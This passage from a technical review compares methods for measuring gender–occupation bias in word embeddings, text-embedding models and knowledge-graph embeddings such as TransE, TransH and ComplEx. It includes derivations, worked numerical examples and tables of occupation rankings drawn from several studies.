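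Word frequency matters here because some occupation names are much more common than others. If "manager" leans male and "seamstress" leans female, part of the gap could come from how common the words are. Frequency could also account for some of the 0.81 agreement between the Google News and web vectors, since a word that is common in one corpus is usually common in the other. It is unlikely to explain why "nurse", a common word, leans female. Comparing occupations of similar frequency and running the same measure on shuffled text as a baseline would help show how much frequency contributes.

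Valentini and Fernandez Slezak tried a measure based on pointwise mutual information instead of word vectors. Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of how many times more often two words occur together than expected by chance. If "nurse" would occur near "she" 100 times by chance but does so 300 times, the value is the logarithm of 3. The measure showed no clear dependence on frequency, although it leaned slightly male throughout. However, a count-based measure could bring back the reporting bias seen with "male nurse", at least if its gender terms include "male" and "female".

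### Job postings and job titles in newer models

Current text-embedding models assign a vector to a whole sentence or document, so a word's contribution can vary with context. Association tests are easy to apply to these models because they need only similarities between vectors.

Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, applied WEAT to 40 synthetic job postings. Half used "agentic" language (e.g. "competitive", "decisive") under titles such as Regional Director, and half used "communal" language (e.g. "collaborative", "supportive") under titles such as Patient Care Coordinator. The attribute words were Caliskan and colleagues' lists of eight male and eight female words, including "son" and "daughter".

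In Google's Gemma embedding model, the agentic postings were more associated with the male words, with an effect size of 1.42 for titles and 1.01 for full descriptions. In Alibaba's Qwen3 embedding model, the effect size for titles was 1.45. All the differences were significant. The p-value for titles was 0.0005 in both models, which is about as low as a test with 2,000 reshuffles can go.

WEAT compares the two sets of postings with each other, so both could be closer to the male words, by different amounts. Kitahara and Yamaguchi are therefore wrong to add that the communal postings must "by construction" be closer to the female words than to the male ones. The job titles also can't be used to separate language from occupation, since a Regional Director and a Patient Care Coordinator do different jobs.

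In the same study, six chat models rated how well each job suited a candidate, on a scale from 1 to 10. Female candidates averaged 6.72 for agentic postings and 7.53 for communal ones, while the difference for men was smaller and not significant. The gap for women remained when the models saw only the job descriptions, but was no longer significant when they saw only the titles. In Gemma, however, the titles had the larger WEAT score. Kitahara and Yamaguchi acknowledge that the chat models and the embedding models were different systems, so this mismatch does not prove that association scores fail to predict behaviour. It is consistent with the conclusion in the title of *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, which describes WEAT as an indicator of bias that researchers later repurposed as a predictor.

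In *Unified Work Embeddings*, De Lange, Decorte and Van Hautte (2025) tested a model they built to match job titles with skills. They started from MPNet, a general-purpose language model, and trained it further on job vacancies and synthetic data. For the test, they used a version of WEAT for sentences. The targets were short sentences such as "Here she is." and "The sons are there.", and the attributes were engineering and creative arts titles from a European classification of occupations.

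| Model | Engineering and arts titles | Career and family |
|---|---|---|
| MPNet, before work training | 1.160 | 0.388 |
| Unified Work Embeddings | 1.570 | 0.392 |
| Work-trained version with ordinary sentence vectors | 1.508 | 0.342 (not significant) |

The finished model compares sentences token by token (a token is a word or part of a word), whereas MPNet compares one vector per sentence. The version in the last row, like MPNet, uses one vector per sentence, and its score for job titles is still well above MPNet's. The increase therefore seems to come from the training on work data, though De Lange and colleagues did not establish which part of the data caused it.

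The career and family scores hardly changed, and the small differences between them mean little. Another work-trained version, which used the finished model's method of comparison but trained for a fixed 600 steps, scored 0.503. A general test of gender and careers would not have shown the change that appeared with actual job titles. De Lange and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and recommend separate audits before anyone uses such a model in hiring.

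### Projection in Wikidata

Bourli adapted projection to a knowledge graph. The gender direction is the entity "female" minus the entity "male", and an occupation's score is the length of its projection onto this direction. There is no need to combine ten pairs, because the graph has only one such pair. The entity "male" also lacks the stray uses that push the word "male" towards the female side in news text.

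Another advantage of a graph is that the researcher can count the facts behind the vectors. Bourli's extract of Wikidata has about 1.68 million men and 336,000 women. The equal opportunity rule compares the share of all men who hold an occupation with the share of all women who do. By this rule, 275 occupations lean male, 146 lean female and 79 are neutral. Bourli then correlated the gaps between these shares with the projections, separately for male-leaning and female-leaning occupations, and did the same for other attributes in FB13, the small Freebase extract. In each cell of the table, the first number is for occupations that lean towards the first group and the second is for those that lean towards the second.

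| Groups compared | Graph | TransE | TransH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Wikidata | −0.14 and −0.07 | 0.86 and 0.87 |
| Catholicism and Judaism | FB13 | 0.77 and 0.55 | 0.82 and 0.48 |
| United States and United Kingdom | FB13 | 0.28 and 0.17 | 0.64 and 0.59 |
| African American and German | FB13 | 0.35 and 0.73 | 0.66 and 0.74 |

The two models had the same facts about gender to learn from, but their scores differed greatly. The average TransE projection was 0.07 for male-leaning occupations and 0.06 for neutral ones. These correlations also imply that the two models' scores can correlate with each other at no more than about 0.43 in either group. This is far below the correlation of 0.81 between two word embeddings trained on different texts, although the figures are not strictly comparable because Bourli looked at each half of the range separately.

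Bourli's explanation is that TransE has trouble with cases like Leonardo's two occupations, a weakness that TransH was designed to correct. Bourli argues that the 268 kinds of relation in the Wikidata extract make the information in the TransE vectors unclear. The FB13 results fit this explanation, since that graph has only 13 relations and all the TransE correlations there are positive. But FB13 is also far smaller, and Bourli did not measure gender in it, so the two tests differ in more than the number of relations.

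Fisher and colleagues' argument that closeness is the wrong measure for graphs does not explain the result on its own, because it also applies to TransH. They also expect distance to become less informative as models grow more complicated, but here the more complicated model did better.

The choice of measure may partly explain this. The gap between the share of all men and the share of all women who hold an occupation is large only for popular occupations. In this graph, a job held by 600 women and no men would have a gap of 0.0018, compared with 0.156 for actor, a job many men also hold. Softball player and netballer have the largest female projections under TransE, and if nearly all the people recorded in those jobs are women, the projections are not obviously mistaken. TransE projections may depend on how exclusively female an occupation is, while TransH projections may depend more on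 how many people hold it. Correlating the projections with the ratio of the two shares would test this idea.

Bourli rejected the ratio, reasoning that a good measure should reflect popularity because experiments on synthetic graphs suggested that popular occupations have the most biased vectors. For text, Valentini and Fernandez Slezak instead regard any dependence on a word's frequency as an error. This disagreement affects how to read the correlations of 0.86 and 0.87, because some of the correlation could come from popularity rather than gender if both the recorded gap and the TransH projection grow with the number of people in an occupation. Reassigning genders at random and retraining the model would show how much, just as shuffling the words did for text.

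TransE failed on the strength of the associations but did better on the simpler question of whether an occupation leans male or female. Bourli tested this by checking which of the two gender entities an occupation's vector was more similar to. TransE agreed with the recorded facts for 75% of male-leaning occupations and 98% of female-leaning ones, slightly better than TransH's 72% and 88%.

A single graph model is therefore a poor basis for claims about how strongly an occupation is gendered. A researcher would have concluded that the strength of the associations is unrelated to the recorded facts if they had used only TransE, and that it follows them closely if they had used only TransH. Ordinary accuracy checks would have given little warning of this, because the two models scored similarly. When Bourli tested them on hidden facts, TransE ranked the correct answer in the top 100 for 87%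 of the facts and TransH for 91%.

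## Tests that change a person's gender in the graph

Fisher and colleagues argue that a test of gender bias should use the model's own score function instead of the distance between vectors, because a graph model links people to occupations only through a relation. They alter a person's vector so that the model scores the person as slightly more male, then record which occupations' scores rise and which fall. A later test changes the person's recorded gender instead.

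Fisher and colleagues' objection to distance is sound when the distance is between a person and an occupation. But WEAT and projection compare occupations with gender terms rather than with people. Whether that comparison is informative in a graph depends on the score function, and they did not work out whether it is for the two functions they used.

### Two married couples

Fisher and colleagues began by comparing real people. They scored every occupation in Wikidata for Barack Obama and for Michelle Obama, and took the difference as the occupation's bias:

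bias = score(Barack, has occupation, occupation) − score(Michelle, has occupation, occupation)

Zoologist was the occupation that most favoured Barack, just ahead of President of the United States, and his top 20 also included supervillain and ballet dancer. Lawyer came first for Michelle, whose top 20 included military commander, an occupation with 1,077 men and no women in the graph.

They then repeated the comparison with Donald and Melania Trump. Only three of the 20 most "male" occupations matched the Obama list (zoologist, entomologist and ornithologist), and only one of the 20 most "female" (editor). Even these matches may not be due to gender, since both husbands were US presidents.

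The reason for the noise is that a person's vector has to fit all of that person's facts, including birthplace, education and relatives. Fisher and colleagues' version of TransE makes this easy to see, because it uses a dot product instead of a distance:

score = (person + relation) · occupation

Subtracting Michelle's score from Barack's cancels the relation and leaves (Barack − Michelle) · occupation. The comparison therefore projects the occupation onto the line between the embeddings of two people, who differ in far more ways than the words "he" and "she" do.

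Fisher and colleagues rejected averaging over many couples, which would remove most individual quirks, because the men and women in Wikidata hold different jobs. The average man would score higher than the average woman for military commander even if the model had only learned each person's own occupation. They wanted to know whether the model would score an occupation higher for someone "purely on the basis of their gender".

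### Moving a person towards "male"

The measure they settled on begins with a single person in the trained model. It uses the gap between the person's scores for the two genders:

m = score(person, gender, male) − score(person, gender, female)

Differentiating m gives the direction in which a small change to the person's vector raises this gap fastest. Fisher and colleagues take one small step that way:

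new person = person + α × (gradient of m)

The step size, α, is 0.01. They then score each occupation before and after the step, and the change is that person's result:

change = score(new person, has occupation, occupation) − score(person, has occupation, occupation)

Finally, they average the changes over everyone in the graph. A positive average means that becoming "more male", by the model's own standard, makes the occupation more likely. The test needs no retraining, so it works on pretrained vectors. It gave much more plausible results than the Obama example did, with engineer on the male side and nurse on the female side.

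### What the measure becomes in TransE

Fisher and colleagues' published formulas allow a simplification that they do not make themselves. In their dot-product TransE, the gap between the two gender scores is

m = (person + gender relation) · (male − female)

The gradient of this expression with respect to the person is male − female, whoever the person is. The new vector is therefore the old one plus α(male − female), and when the old occupation score is subtracted from the new one, almost everything cancels:

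change = α (male − female) · occupation

Suppose "male" is at (1, 0), "female" at (0, 1), "nurse" at (0.2, 0.9) and "engineer" at (0.9, 0.3). Put a person at (0.5, 0.5) and let "has occupation" be (0.1, 0.2), so that their sum is (0.6, 0.7). Nurse and engineer both score 0.75. A step of 0.01 toward "male" and away from "female" moves the person to (0.51, 0.49), which lowers nurse to 0.743 and raises engineer to 0.756. The short formula gives the same changes, 0.01 × (0.2 − 0.9) = −0.007 for nurse and 0.01 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.006 for engineer. The changes would be the same for a person starting at (−0.3, 0.8), so averaging over every human in Wikidata gives the same result as testing one person.

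The result is an unnormalised projection of the occupation onto the gender direction. Bourli's projection differs only in that it divides by the length of that direction and drops the sign. Ethayarajh and colleagues' relational inner product for word embeddings has the same form, apart from a constant factor and a different way of finding the direction. In *Understanding Gender Bias in Knowledge Base Embeddings*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2022) describe the product (male − female) · occupation as a measure borrowed from work on word embeddings and argue that it may not suit TransE's training objective. This product is Fisher and colleagues' measure without the step size.

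For TransE, the claimed contrast between measures for words and measures for graphs largely disappears. This also supports the use of projection, because projection onto male − female is exactly how far a small move towards "male" shifts an occupation's score. Bourli's poor results for projection in TransE are therefore a warning about the graph measure too, although Bourli used a different extract of Wikidata and a separate training run.

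The remaining difference from cosine similarity is that the length of the occupation's vector affects the result. If "banker" were at (3, 2), its score would change by 0.01, more than engineer's 0.006, even though its cosine with the gender direction would be lower (0.20 against 0.45). Fisher and colleagues' largest published change for gender in Wikidata is 0.174. With a step of 0.01, that requires a dot product of 17.4, and vectors of length 1 could produce at most 2. Their vectors must therefore have been longer than 1, and occupations with unusually long vectors may have been more likely to rank near either end.

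Zero is not a neutral point on this scale either. If most occupations lie somewhat towards the male side, a step towards "male" raises nearly all of their scores. This changes a model's ranking of occupations only if some rise more than others. If nurse gains 0.002 while the occupations ranked near it gain 0.006, nurse drops in the ranking despite its positive score. Fisher and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by reporting the top and bottom of the list rather than the sign of each score.

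The derivation also weakens the reason given for rejecting averages over many couples. In the usual distance version of TransE, a perfect fit would make every man's vector plus "has gender" equal "male", and every woman's vector plus "has gender" equal "female". The average man minus the average woman would then equal male − female, so both methods would project occupations onto the same line. The dot-product version has no such exact target, but training still moves "male" towards each recorded man's vector plus the relation. The gender direction can therefore include other differences between the recorded men and women, such as their jobs.

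Fisher and colleagues suggest that their measure detects biases that simple counts would miss. In their example, which concerns ethnicity, the vectors associate "publisher" more strongly with Jewish people than with African Americans, although the graph has 16 Jewish publishers and 18 African American ones. But the graph has only 1,588 Jewish people and 16,280 African Americans, so about 1% of the Jewish people are publishers, compared with 0.1% of the African Americans. Comparing these percentages would have revealed the same association.

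### Other models

ComplEx multiplies vectors instead of adding them, so the two relations no longer cancel. With ordinary numbers in place of complex ones, the same steps give

change = α × sum of (gender relation × occupation relation × (male − female) × occupation)

where the multiplication runs component by component. The two relations act as weights. (With complex numbers, the formula also reverses the sign of the imaginary parts of the gender relation and the occupation, and keeps the real part of the sum.) The person drops out here too.

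The weights can reverse the direction in which a score changes. If the gender relation is (1, 1) and the occupation relation is (0.5, 2), the scores for nurse and engineer in the earlier example change by −0.017 and −0.0015. A plain projection would still put engineer on the male side, but in this model a move towards "male" lowers its score. Fisher and colleagues' warning about closeness therefore holds for ComplEx.

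Scores can't be compared between models. Doubling every vector in dot-product TransE would leave its predictions in the same order but make every change four times as large. *Towards Automatic Bias Detection in Knowledge Graphs* (Keidar, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) applied the measure to four models trained on a Freebase extract. The average score for gender was 1.566 in TransE, 0.208 in DistMult, 0.047 in ComplEx and 0.010 in RotatE, a model that treats relations as rotations.

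Gender scored higher than language or nationality in TransE and DistMult, but language scored highest in ComplEx and RotatE, so differences of scale cannot explain all of the disagreement between the embeddings. Kraft and Usbeck conclude that researchers should use the measure only to compare biases within one kind of embedding.

Rankings of occupations avoid the problem of scale, but they have not agreed reliably either. In *Diversity matters*, Das, Guda and colleagues (2023) trained TransE and ComplEx on Wikidata facts about people from 13 countries and regions, then ranked the occupations in each place with Fisher and colleagues' measure. They calculated the overlap between the two models' lists as the number of occupations on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The table gives this overlap for the top 80 occupations in four places, and the overlap expected between two random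 lists.

| Place | Occupations | Most male | Most female | Random lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 100 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Arabian Peninsula | 200 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| India | 430 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| United States | 1,886 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

For Kenya, each list contains 80 of only 100 occupations, so two random lists would agree as much as the models' lists do. Agreement for the Arabian Peninsula is only slightly better than chance. Das and colleagues single out both as places where the models agree relatively well. For American men, the two models' rankings agree no more than random lists would.

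The fault may lie in how Das and colleagues applied the measure. In Fisher and colleagues' results for a Freebase extract, TransE and ComplEx share 12 of the 20 most female occupations, though only 4 of the 20 most male. Their tables exclude occupations with fewer than 20 people, whereas Das and colleagues included any occupation with at least one man and one woman. A vector trained on so few people could end up almost anywhere. Das and colleagues' version of TransE also adds up absolute differences instead of taking a dot product, so the simple projection formula does not apply to it.

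That choice also affects what the study could find out about countries. All 13 places shared one set of vectors, and Das and colleagues averaged the changes over the people of each place separately. With dot-product TransE, an occupation's score would have been the same everywhere, because it doesn't depend on the people. Rankings could have differed between places only if the lists of available occupations differed.

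### Errors for the women and men in an occupation

Du and colleagues' group bias doesn't alter anyone. It takes the people whom the graph already lists under an occupation and compares how well the model links the women and the men to it. The error for each person is a squared distance:

error = |person + has occupation − occupation|²

group bias = mean error for women in the occupation − mean error for men in the occupation

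A positive group bias means the model links men to the occupation more easily. Du and colleagues used TransE vectors trained on FB5M, a large extract of Freebase, and included occupations with at least 400 people and both genders. Engineer, with 3,761 men and 113 women, has a group bias of 0.063, and nurse, with 36 men and 466 women, has a group bias of −0.098. Animator leans slightly female, at −0.017, although men outnumber women by almost six to one, so the ratio of men to women can't be the only influence on the score.

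The group bias also depends on how much the members of each group differ from one another. Suppose that, in one dimension, two men miss the occupation by −0.1 and 0.1, and two women miss it by −0.3 and 0.3. Both groups are centred on the occupation, but their mean squared errors are 0.01 and 0.09, so the group bias is 0.08, which is higher than engineer's. Women with more varied careers could produce this result even if the occupation's vector did not lean towards "male". The model would still be less accurate for those women, but the cause would not be a stereotype about the job.

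### Changing one recorded fact

For their measure of individual bias, Du and colleagues imagine two versions of the graph that differ only in one person's gender entry:

individual bias = error when the graph records the person as female − error when it records the person as male

If the value is positive, the occupation is harder to predict when the person is a woman. Calculating the value exactly would require retraining the model for every person. One training run took about 40 minutes on the hardware used, so retraining for the 3,874 engineers alone would have taken more than 100 days.

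Du and colleagues avoid this with an influence function, which estimates the effect of a change in the training data without retraining. A trained vector sits where the pulls from all of its facts balance. Replacing "female" with "male" removes one pull and adds another, and the curvature of the training loss indicates how far the vector would move before the pulls balanced again. To keep the calculation simple, Du and colleagues ignore the way in which one vector's movement would shift the others. They arrive at

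individual bias ≈ −4 (person + has occupation − occupation) · (male − female) / (a × T)

a = N − 2T / E

T is the number of triples in the graph, E is the number of entities, and N is the number of times the person appears in a triple.

Each triple contains two entities, so 2T / E is the average number of appearances per entity, and a is the person's excess over that average. If the average is 4, someone who appears 10 times has an a of 6 and someone who appears 100 times has an a of 96. The same change of gender then has one-sixteenth as much effect on the second person. This is reasonable because changing one fact should barely move a vector that also depends on 99 others. But the formula fails for people with few links. In this example, it divides by zero at exactly 4 appearances, and the sign of the bias reverses below 4. Du and colleagues add a positive constant to a to prevent this,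 and they note that most people in their data appear hundreds or thousands of times.

The rest of the formula depends on the direction in which the model misses. Using the gender and engineer vectors from the earlier example, suppose that adding the "has occupation" vector to one engineer's vector gives (0.6, 0.5). The miss is (−0.3, 0.2), and its dot product with male − female is −0.5, so the individual bias is positive, meaning that recording this person as male would bring the prediction closer. For another engineer, whose sum is (1, 0.1), the dot product is 0.3 and the bias is negative. Two people in the same job can therefore have biases of opposite sign, and a person whom the model fits perfectly has no bias, even if the occupation is strongly male or female.

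This makes individual scores hard to combine. Du and colleagues found that women mostly have positive values while men's are more widely spread. In a mostly female occupation, a plain average therefore gives the most weight to the people whose scores tend to point towards "male". Across occupations, plain averages had a correlation of only about 0.27 with group bias. When Du and colleagues averaged the women and the men separately and added the two results, the correlation rose to about 0.50. That is a clear improvement, but a correlation of 0.50 still means that the two measures share only a quarter of their variation. (Both also correlate with American employment figures.)

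To check the approximation, Du and colleagues removed between 500 and 5,000 triples at a time, retrained the model and compared the actual change in group bias with the estimate. The correlation was above 0.95 for every occupation, but correlation does not show whether the estimates are the right size, and for mathematicians the estimated changes were roughly three times the actual ones. Du and colleagues do not report retraining after changing a single person's gender, so the check is only indirect for individual bias.

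Du and colleagues compare individual bias with a version of Fisher and colleagues' measure adapted to squared distance. The adapted score depends on the person's position, and differs from individual bias mainly in that it does not depend on the person's number of links. For journalists the two measures mostly agreed, but many people had a positive score on the adapted measure and almost no individual bias. Du and colleagues conclude that accounting for the number of links avoids overestimating bias for well-connected people. This criticism does not apply directly to Fisher and colleagues' published results, because in their dot-product TransE an occupation's score is the same for every person.

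### Whether the change isolates gender

Du and colleagues argue that individual bias shows causation because everything except gender stays the same. This is true of the narrow question of how much one gender triple affects one prediction. That would be the right question for an editor who had entered someone's gender wrongly and wanted to know how correcting it would change the prediction.

Changing a person's gender in the graph may not measure the effect of gender on the model's prediction. For example, the graph might record a footballer as a woman with a typically female first name, a husband and a place in a women's team. Changing only the gender entry produces a man with the same name and husband who plays for the same women's team. The model can still learn from those facts that this person resembles other women, so a small change in the prediction would not show that gender is unimportant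 to the prediction.

Ma, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Fair Node Representations with Graph Counterfactual Fairness*, raise this objection about graphs in general. Their example is a bank that uses a graph of social contacts to judge loan applications. Changing only an applicant's recorded race ignores how race influences where the applicant lives and whom they know. It also leaves the race of the applicant's contacts unchanged, although a model can use that information too. A survey, *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs* (2023), likewise describes as "not valid in most situations" the assumption that a sensitive attribute has no effect on other attributes or links.

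Some of the facts left in place are closely tied to occupation. Keidar and colleagues trained a classifier to predict professions from Wikidata vectors, and measured how much its predictions differed between people with different values of an attribute. On a scale from 0 to 2, first names scored between 0.51 and 0.63, depending on the embedding model, and positions in a sports team scored between 1.11 and 1.26. First names also reflect nationality and period, so these figures do not measure gender alone. But in a test of language models, *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) found that occupations were predicted more accurately from biographies when the gender suggested by a first name matched the occupation's stereotype.

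This affects how to interpret Du and colleagues' adjustment for the number of links. A well-connected person has a low individual bias because many other facts determine the vector. If several of those facts also indicate gender, the gender triple is redundant, and the person could score near zero even if the model relies heavily on gender.

Fisher and colleagues' measure does not have this problem, because it moves the vector directly and other facts do not limit the change. It has the opposite weakness, because the gender direction may include differences in career or period that happen to separate the men and women in the graph. The measure can then attribute to gender an effect that comes from something else.

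Ma and colleagues propose changing the related facts as well. Their method takes the part of the graph most relevant to a person, changes the sensitive attribute of the person or of their neighbours, and uses a trained model to generate features and links to match the new value. This requires causal assumptions that are contentious for gender and work. For example, someone would have to decide whether a nurse born in 1850 would still have been a nurse as a man. A more modest test would change the gender entry alone, then the gender and the first name, then the team as well, and report how the prediction changes at each stage.

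## Which occupations recur and which do not

Nurse is the clearest example of an occupation that leans female in both word embeddings and knowledge-graph embeddings. Homemaker, hair stylist and socialite also lean female in both, while architect, engineer, finance and military roles lean male. Most other occupations in the published rankings appear for only one type of embedding. Much of this mismatch comes from which jobs researchers chose to test and how many people they required in each job, so a job's absence from a ranking is weak evidence that it has no gender lean in that model.

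### The published rankings

Bolukbasi and colleagues projected 327 occupations onto the she–he direction and printed the twelve at each end. They left out titles that state a gender, such as "businesswoman". In *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data*, Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018) provide a second ranking from text, covering 62 occupations from British employment statistics. They used GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and newswire articles, and measured how close each occupation lay to the male and female words in a dictionary that psychologists use.

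The table sets these beside the rankings from knowledge graphs. Fisher and colleagues printed 20 occupations for each gender, and the table gives the first 12. Bourli printed five. The entries from Du and colleagues are examples, not the extremes of a ranking. The numbers in brackets are the number of women, then the number of men, recorded in that occupation in the graph.

| Ranking | Female side | Male side |
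|---|---|---|
| Bolukbasi and colleagues: Google News, word2vec | homemaker, nurse, receptionist, librarian, socialite, hairdresser, nanny, bookkeeper, stylist, housekeeper, interior designer, guidance counselor | maestro, skipper, protege, philosopher, captain, architect, financier, warrior, broadcaster, magician, fighter pilot, boss |
| Sutton and colleagues: Wikipedia and newswire, GloVe | housekeeper, nurse, therapist, bartender, psychologist, designer, pharmacist, supervisor, radiographer, underwriter | manager, engineer, coach, executive, surveyor, secretary, architect, driver, police, caretaker, director |
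| Fisher and colleagues: Wikidata, TransE | nun (1,754/8), feminist (1,441/26), soprano (110/2), suffragette (1,073/0), mezzo-soprano (28/0), salonnière (444/16), homekeeper (322/1), princess (128/0), queen consort (21/0), activist (2,102/1,344), nurse (1,896/212), woman of letters (165/10) | baritone (0/44), military commander (0/1,077), banker (280/6,664), racing driver (139/3,152), engineer (1,124/27,333), explorer (315/5,360), luthier (0/261), chess composer (4/614), Formula One driver (3/681), prelate (2/1,573), forestry scientist (1/147), count (13/102) |
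| Fisher and colleagues: Freebase, ComplEx | gravure idol (62/0), fitness professional (24/12), nude glamour model (511/1), showgirl (41/0), nun (41/0), socialite (81/11), art model (22/2), key hair stylist (43/11), jewellery designer (39/9), fashion model (508/32), nurse (185/20), supermodel (95/9) | an entry with a code but no name (8/160), detective (2/27), trumpeter (6/346), gangster (0/45), private investigator (4/18), football manager (5/587), trombonist (1/196), session musician (7/184), sailor (23/429), bodyguard (2/33), bandleader (32/533), footballer (227/13,321) |
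| Fisher and colleagues: Freebase, TransE | gravure idol (62/0), nude glamour model (511/1), nurse (185/20), fashion model (508/32), pin-up girl (55/0), socialite (81/11), model (4,680/1,354), housework (38/0), hair stylist (307/109), stripper (52/6), ballet dancer (237/104), prostitute (63/0) | baseball umpire (0/88), Holy Roman Emperor (0/23), opera composer (0/77), lighting director (2/31), surveying (0/59), arranger (0/21), jockey (2/124), impresario (1/79), electrician (0/43), Nordic combined skier (0/65), visual effects animator (2/27), keytarist (3/35) |
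| Bourli: Wikidata, TransE | softball player, netballer, glamour model, Playboy Playmate, fashion model | bishop, antiquarian, archbishop, flying ace, colonial administrator |
| Bourli: Wikidata, TransH | actor, singer, athletics competitor, model, announcer | footballer, politician, American football player, military personnel, Australian rules football player |
| Du and colleagues: Freebase, TransE | nurse (466/36), model (5,876/1,595), animator (235/1,342) | soldier (78/3,110), engineer (113/3,761), singer (13,155/17,260) |

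(A salonnière hosted a literary salon, a luthier makes stringed instruments and a gravure idol is a Japanese pin-up model.)

The table corrects the counts for the female occupations in Freebase under TransE. Fisher and colleagues printed 20 women and 185 men as nurses, and one woman and 511 men as nude glamour models. Their ComplEx list, which comes from the same graph, has the numbers reversed. Twelve occupations appear on both lists, and all their counts match if the TransE columns are swapped, so the column headings are almost certainly in the wrong order. The counts for the male occupations do not have this problem.

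### Occupations that lean the same way in text and in graphs

Nurse appears in both text rankings, in all three of Fisher and colleagues' rankings, and among Du and colleagues' examples. Women make up 90% of the nurses recorded in Wikidata and in the smaller Freebase extract, and 93% of those in the larger extract.

Other matching occupations have different names. "Homemaker", the most female occupation in the Google News vectors, corresponds to "homekeeper" in Wikidata and "housework" in Freebase. "Hairdresser" and "stylist" correspond to Freebase's "hair stylist" and "key hair stylist", who is in charge of hair on a film set. "Socialite" has the same name in Google News and Freebase. Design work also recurs, as interior designer and designer in the word embeddings, jewellery designer in Freebase and textile artist in Wikidata (714 women and 195 men).

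On the male side, "financier" in the news vectors is similar to "banker" in Wikidata, where only 4% of bankers are women. "Fighter pilot" is close to Bourli's "flying ace", a pilot credited with shooting down several enemy aircraft. "Warrior" and "captain" are looser matches for "soldier" and "military commander", because a captain in a newspaper may lead a cricket team. The best matches are "architect" and "engineer", which have the same names in all the sources. "Architect" is on the male side of both text rankings, and Du and colleagues report a group bias of 0.073 for it in Freebase, slightly above the 0.063 for "engineer".

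Female occupations recur more than male ones, even between knowledge graphs. Of Fisher and colleagues' 20 most female occupations in Wikidata, four are also in the Freebase ComplEx list: nun, nurse, prostitute and fashion model. The corresponding male lists have no occupation in common. The Wikidata lists share three female occupations and one male occupation (jockey) with the Freebase TransE lists.

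The spacing of the scores may help explain this. In Freebase under TransE, the 20th most male occupation has a score 79% as high as the first, compared with 44% for the 20th most female occupation. When scores are close together, a small change in the vectors can reorder many of the occupations. The male list could therefore change a great deal from one training run to another, even if the model's overall associations between men and occupations stayed the same.

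### Occupations gendered by definition

Some of the agreement has nothing to do with stereotypes. A model that associates "abbess" with women has learned what the word means.

Bolukbasi and colleagues identified gender-specific words by searching a dictionary for words whose definitions mention terms such as "woman", "man", "wife" or "brother", then removing those that did not clearly qualify. This left 218 words, including "nun", "maid", "ballerina", "handyman" and "baritone". They classed doubtful cases as neutral. For example, they counted "rabbi" as neutral because Reform congregations recognise women as rabbis.

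The boundary is still uncertain. The list includes "baritone" but not "soprano". When ten crowd workers rated soprano and baritone as an analogy for "she" and "he", four called it appropriate and five called it a stereotype. By contrast, all ten called nun and priest appropriate, and only one called it a stereotype.

In Fisher and colleagues' Wikidata ranking, seven of the 20 most female occupations are arguably female by definition: nun, abbess, princess, queen consort, woman of letters, soprano and mezzo-soprano. Adding maid and suffragette makes nine. Among the most male occupations, only baritone and count are clearly male by definition. The most female occupations are therefore a poor measure of how stereotyped the model is, because nearly half of them would also rank there in a model with no stereotypes. Nurse, homekeeper, textile artist and fashion model are better evidence of stereotyping.

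The imbalance may reflect how English names occupations. Bolukbasi and colleagues cite linguistic research on words such as "actor", which refer by default to the dominant group, while women get a marked form such as "actress". A language with many special titles for women will have many occupation words that are female by definition.

Wikidata's records do not always match the gender in an occupation's definition, however. It lists eight men as nuns, ten men as women of letters and 13 women as counts. Some of these entries are probably mistakes, and others may come from translating a title with no exact English equivalent.

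A single label such as "male by definition" also does not distinguish occupations closed to women by rule from those that are mostly male by custom. The Catholic Church ordains only men, but Wikidata's "priest" covers other churches as well and includes 270 women alongside 21,781 men. Formula One has no rule against women, yet Wikidata records three female drivers and 681 male ones. A study of bias could reasonably exclude Catholic priests and keep Formula One drivers.

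### Occupations found mainly in one source

Receptionist, librarian, nanny, bookkeeper and guidance counselor are among the twelve most female-associated occupations in the Google News embedding, but none appears in the table's knowledge-graph rankings. These jobs are common, but people seldom get an entry in a knowledge graph for doing them.

Receptionist appears elsewhere only in Das and colleagues, who name it among the female occupations that DistMult ranked highly in Wikidata. This is weak evidence, because DistMult learned the graph poorly. In a test that ranked each true fact against 50 false ones, the average of 1 divided by the true fact's rank was 0.23 for DistMult, compared with 0.68 for TransE and 0.77 for ComplEx.

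Suffragette, racing driver, chess composer and glamour model appear only in the graph rankings. One reason is that graphs divide occupations very finely. Seven of the 20 most female occupations in Freebase under ComplEx are kinds of model, from art model to supermodel, so one association takes up about a third of the list. Graphs can also include vaguer occupations than a researcher would choose for a test on text. Das and colleagues found "expert" among TransE's female occupations in Wikidata, and "specialist" and "leader" among its male ones.

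Several occupations that seem specific to graphs also appear in text. "Footballer" is not among the twelve most male occupations in Google News, but Bolukbasi and colleagues say the word has a strong male bias. Their rated analogies include the pairs soprano and baritone, and nun and priest, and all four occupations are in Fisher and colleagues' Wikidata lists.

Softball player and netballer are the most female occupations in Bourli's TransE ranking. The news analogies include softball/baseball, which eight of the ten workers called a stereotype, and netball/rugby, which six did. The association in the news text is similar, but it is with the sport rather than the athlete's job title.

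### Minimum numbers and popularity

Bourli included only occupations held by more than 500 people, while Fisher and colleagues set the minimum at 20. Applied to Fisher and colleagues' counts, Bourli's minimum would remove ten of the 20 most female occupations in Wikidata but only five of the 20 most male, because the graph records fewer women. Homekeeper, with 323 people, would be among those removed, so nothing can be inferred from its absence from Bourli's rankings.

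Du and colleagues, like Das and colleagues, include only occupations in which both genders are present. In Fisher and colleagues' data, this rule would exclude suffragette and military commander, two of the most one-sided occupations in the graph.

The rankings also differ in how much they favour popular occupations. Going by recorded facts alone, Bourli's five most male occupations are footballer, politician, university teacher, baseball player and lawyer, and the five most female are actor, singer, model, writer and television actor. Five of these ten are also in the TransH ranking, but none are in the TransE ranking. The TransH and TransE rankings have no occupations in common.

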